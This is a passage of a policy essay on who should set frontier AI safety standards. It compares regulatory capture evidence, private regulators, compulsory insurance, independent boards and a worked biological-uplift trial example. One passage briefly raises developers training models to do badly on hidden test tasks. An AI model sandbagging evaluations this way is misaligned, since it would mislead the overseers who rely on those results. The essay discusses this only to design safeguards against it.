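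A newer study, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, used news coverage of major AI events to identify 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The paper's examples include public officials who own shares in the companies they regulate, as well as large donations to political parties. News articles can show that a company tried to influence a decision, but rarely that officials would otherwise have decided differently, which Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires.

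*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, which is one theory of how companies capture them. The study covered 2,664 public comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles as business comments did. Businesses mostly cited websites, and they were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work.

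Citation counts do not measure influence, because the comments leave out lobbying and private meetings, and a company that officials already listen to may not need to cite much in public. Businesses may also leave some of the work to their trade associations, which cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Still, the result weakens companies' claim that their expertise qualifies them to write standards, since they have put rather little of that expertise on the public record.

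### Why not let the government write them?

A government agency has no product to sell, but Ball doubts that one could keep up. Fixed pay scales and slow hiring make it hard to recruit experts, and agencies tend to adopt new technology late, although testing AI will probably require using AI. Congress may also provide too little money. The bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties, but in 2025 Ball described it as underfunded and dependent on outdated computer systems. An agency without enough experts may turn to the AI companies for help, and *Law Proofing the Future* warns that those companies have a stake in the outcome.

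Ball also argues that a central regulator would face pressure from many groups besides AI companies. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lobby it for rules that protect their work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI system's output. Politicians might intervene directly, as they did with American accounting standards in 2009.

Some of these problems are less serious than they sound. Ball concedes that the British and American AI institutes managed to hire able people. The Chinese government also produced detailed standards quickly. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a committee under the national standards administration had turned them into numerical tests. Hadfield and Clark explain that a developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse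 at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

Nobody yet knows how these tests affect the quality and cost of Chinese models. A refusal test also does not measure what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. The rules behind the tests require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", an example of how a government that can write standards quickly can add its politics to them just as quickly.

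Ball argues that weighing one group's interests against another's is political work that belongs to legislatures, not technical agencies. Deciding how much danger to accept in return for a model's benefits is this kind of work, so his argument also counts against letting AI developers write the standards.

### Private regulators under public control

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to choose the methods. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate, and each regulator would find its own way to keep its customers below that rate. A regulator that missed the target could lose its licence.

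The idea is harder to apply to biological weapons, because regulators can't wait for attacks to happen and then count them. Hadfield and Clark instead suggest a general requirement that a testing company provide high confidence that skilled attackers could not use the model to get better at making certain toxins. A government-appointed expert group would decide what counted as high confidence and make the requirement more specific over time. Without outcomes to count, that group's judgement in effect becomes the standard, so its independence matters as much as the private regulator's.

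Competition among private regulators could also fail. Hadfield and Clark say such a market would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a particular kind of AI. Their plan is attractive partly because a government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears for frontier AI, where there might be as many regulators as developers.

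Ball's version is voluntary. Private bodies would publish safety standards and audit developers against them every year. A developer that met the standards could not be sued for harm caused by people who misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A public commission would license the private bodies, but it would mainly judge their technical competence and would have no broad power to make rules. Ball would let lawmakers set specific targets once there was more evidence, so at first the private bodies would decide much of what counts as safe enough.

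Ball would discourage lenient standards by punishing a negligent private body's customers along with it. If the body ignored one developer's failures, the commission could revoke its licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their protection from lawsuits. Each developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency. As with licences under the FRONTIER Act, the threat works only if failures are discovered, and the commission might hesitate to punish careful companies for a rival's mistake. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct.

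The most direct objection to both plans is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives private verifiers a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replies that verifiers will compete on quality because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That may be true, but developers may not want strict verifiers either. In Gujarat, factories chose their own auditors, who greatly underreported pollution.

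Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promises that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter will be three separate bodies. The separation is incomplete if testers propose their own benchmarks, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, because they then write part of the standard. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

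### Would insurers be better referees?

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer could require a biological test before it covered a model, and charge more if the safeguards were weak. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer would lose its own money if it was too lenient.

Insurance has improved safety before. Trout reports that after American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the research behind the article was done before Trout took that job. Workplace injuries are also common enough for an insurer to learn quickly which precautions work.

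Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and the victims bear the rest. An article in Lawfare calls this the judgment-proof problem. If the law required $10 billion of insurance, the insurer's expected loss would be $100 million, or 1% of the expected damage. The insurer would have some reason to be careful, though much less than the public has.

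Requiring more insurance would help only if insurers were willing to sell it. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough insurance for lawsuits over much smaller harms. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could not reliably verify customers' precautions.

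Trout answers that insurers can price rare disasters when they cover them knowingly. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. AI risks may be harder to price, because a developer may replace its best model within months, while a reactor keeps much the same design for decades.

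Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, if ordinary insurers refuse to cover catastrophes. Each developer would have a reason to insist that the others take care, since it would share their losses. No single company would control the board, but the developers together would own the body that set the safety conditions, which would bring back a form of industry authorship. The mutual might still work better than SAFA, the developers' planned standards body, because its members would lose money when the rules failed.

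Another possibility is a catastrophe bond. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a bond in which investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer. The money would sit in safe assets, so it would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. Investors would risk losing it if a defined catastrophe happened. Somebody would still have to write that definition, and a developer that wrote it narrowly could make the bond look low-risk even if its model was dangerous.

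Compulsory insurance is therefore a useful addition to safety standards, particularly for moderate losses that happen often enough for insurers to price, but it is a poor substitute for a public decision about catastrophic risk.

### A standing board with no industry money

The standing board that Manheim and colleagues propose would set standards for the whole process of building a model, not just the finished product, because an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that are invisible in the final model. Before training a model, developers could also record what they expect it to be able to do. If the model then did much more than predicted, auditors would know that its developers did not understand it as well as they thought.

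The board would involve people AI might harm, as well as developers, auditors and regulators. It could change its standards without waiting for a new law. However, its independence would depend on who could appoint and dismiss its members, as the recent replacement of most of the American audit board shows.

Hassabis proposed a body to which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. In July 2026, three authors writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, two of them former government AI advisers, set conditions for this kind of body. They would put safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation in separate hands, with separate funding. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, but their money should not influence the specifications that define "safe".

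This condition would be hard to meet. Government money comes with political control, and private donors often have their own interests. Fortune reports that Brundage's institute, which campaigns for audits, has taken donations from an AI insurance company and from current and former employees of frontier developers. Compulsory fees like those that brokers pay to FINRA would protect the body from pressure by any single company, but would not meet the condition in the Council on Foreign Relations piece.

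The paper also asks whether the body would have guaranteed access to models or would need each company's permission. If it got early access to every frontier model, it would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Allied governments may also be reluctant to accept international standards from an American body funded by industry, even if its tests are good.

### Do lessons from other industries apply?

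Frontier AI has very few companies, which makes peer pressure easier to apply but expelling a member much harder. Peer pressure worked among 26 nuclear utilities, and it might work among five or six developers too. FINRA can expel one of its many brokers without disturbing the market, but a government that relies on a developer's models for defence might not let anyone expel it.

AI also changes faster than any industry that earlier standards bodies dealt with. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so a standard that applies to "a model" may leave unclear when a new test is due. Ball would regulate the company instead, including its internal practices. This would suit standards for management and security, but someone would still have to decide how large a change to a model should trigger a new biological test.

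AI's lack of a long accident record may be its most important difference from nuclear power and auditing, where Three Mile Island and Enron prompted the reforms. People have to choose AI standards before a comparable disaster reveals the flaws in the old ones. A developer that thinks a limit is too strict and a regulator that thinks it is too lax can both have a reasonable case, and there may be no data to settle the argument. Who decides therefore matters more in AI than in an industry where accidents soon expose a bad rule.

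### Dividing up one standard

Suppose a standard forbids developers to release a model that makes novices much more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks. The tasks are harmless but resemble steps in making a biological weapon. In a trial, 30% of novices with a search engine complete them, compared with 45% of novices who also have the model. The developer may release the model if the limit is half of all novices completing the tasks, but not if it is an increase of ten percentage points. Both limits sound reasonable, and choosing between them requires more than knowledge of biology.

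The standard also has to specify what counts as proof, and whoever writes that part can affect whether a model is released without changing the limit. If each group in the trial has only 20 novices, a real difference of 15 points would be statistically significant only about one time in six, compared with almost nine times in ten if each group has 200. A company that wrote the rule could therefore promise to hold back any model "shown to" help novices, run a small trial and nearly always release. If the company had to show that the extra help was below the limit, a small trial would usually count against release.

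Companies are well placed to draft the laboratory tasks, the methods for bringing out a model's full abilities, and the safeguards. An independent body should decide the comparison group, the limit, the minimum size of the trial, and who has to prove what. It should also keep some tasks secret so that developers cannot train a model to do badly on them. The proposals divide this work differently.

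| Position | What companies could draft | Who would decide the limit and what counts as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Company authorship | Everything | The company |
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Tasks, methods and safeguards, which a private regulator could accept or replace | The government sets a principle, and its expert group applies it |
| Ball's private governance | Tasks, methods and safeguards, which a licensed private body could accept or replace | The private body, under a public licence |
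| Compulsory insurance | Tasks, methods and safeguards, as part of an application for cover | The insurer, through its prices and conditions |
| Manheim and colleagues' standards board | Proposals on technical points | The board |
| The Council on Foreign Relations authors' design | Shared testing tools | A body that takes no money from AI companies |

Regulatory markets and the last two designs come closest to the division suggested here, because a body outside the industry would decide how much help is too much. Ball's plan could come close too if the public commission set the limit and left the testing methods to the private bodies.

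An independent body can control the limit without making the standard slow to update. A developer that finds a new way to bring out dangerous abilities should be able to add it to the test the same day. But if it wants to drop a task, shrink the trial or raise the limit, it should have to publish its reasons and wait for the independent body to agree.
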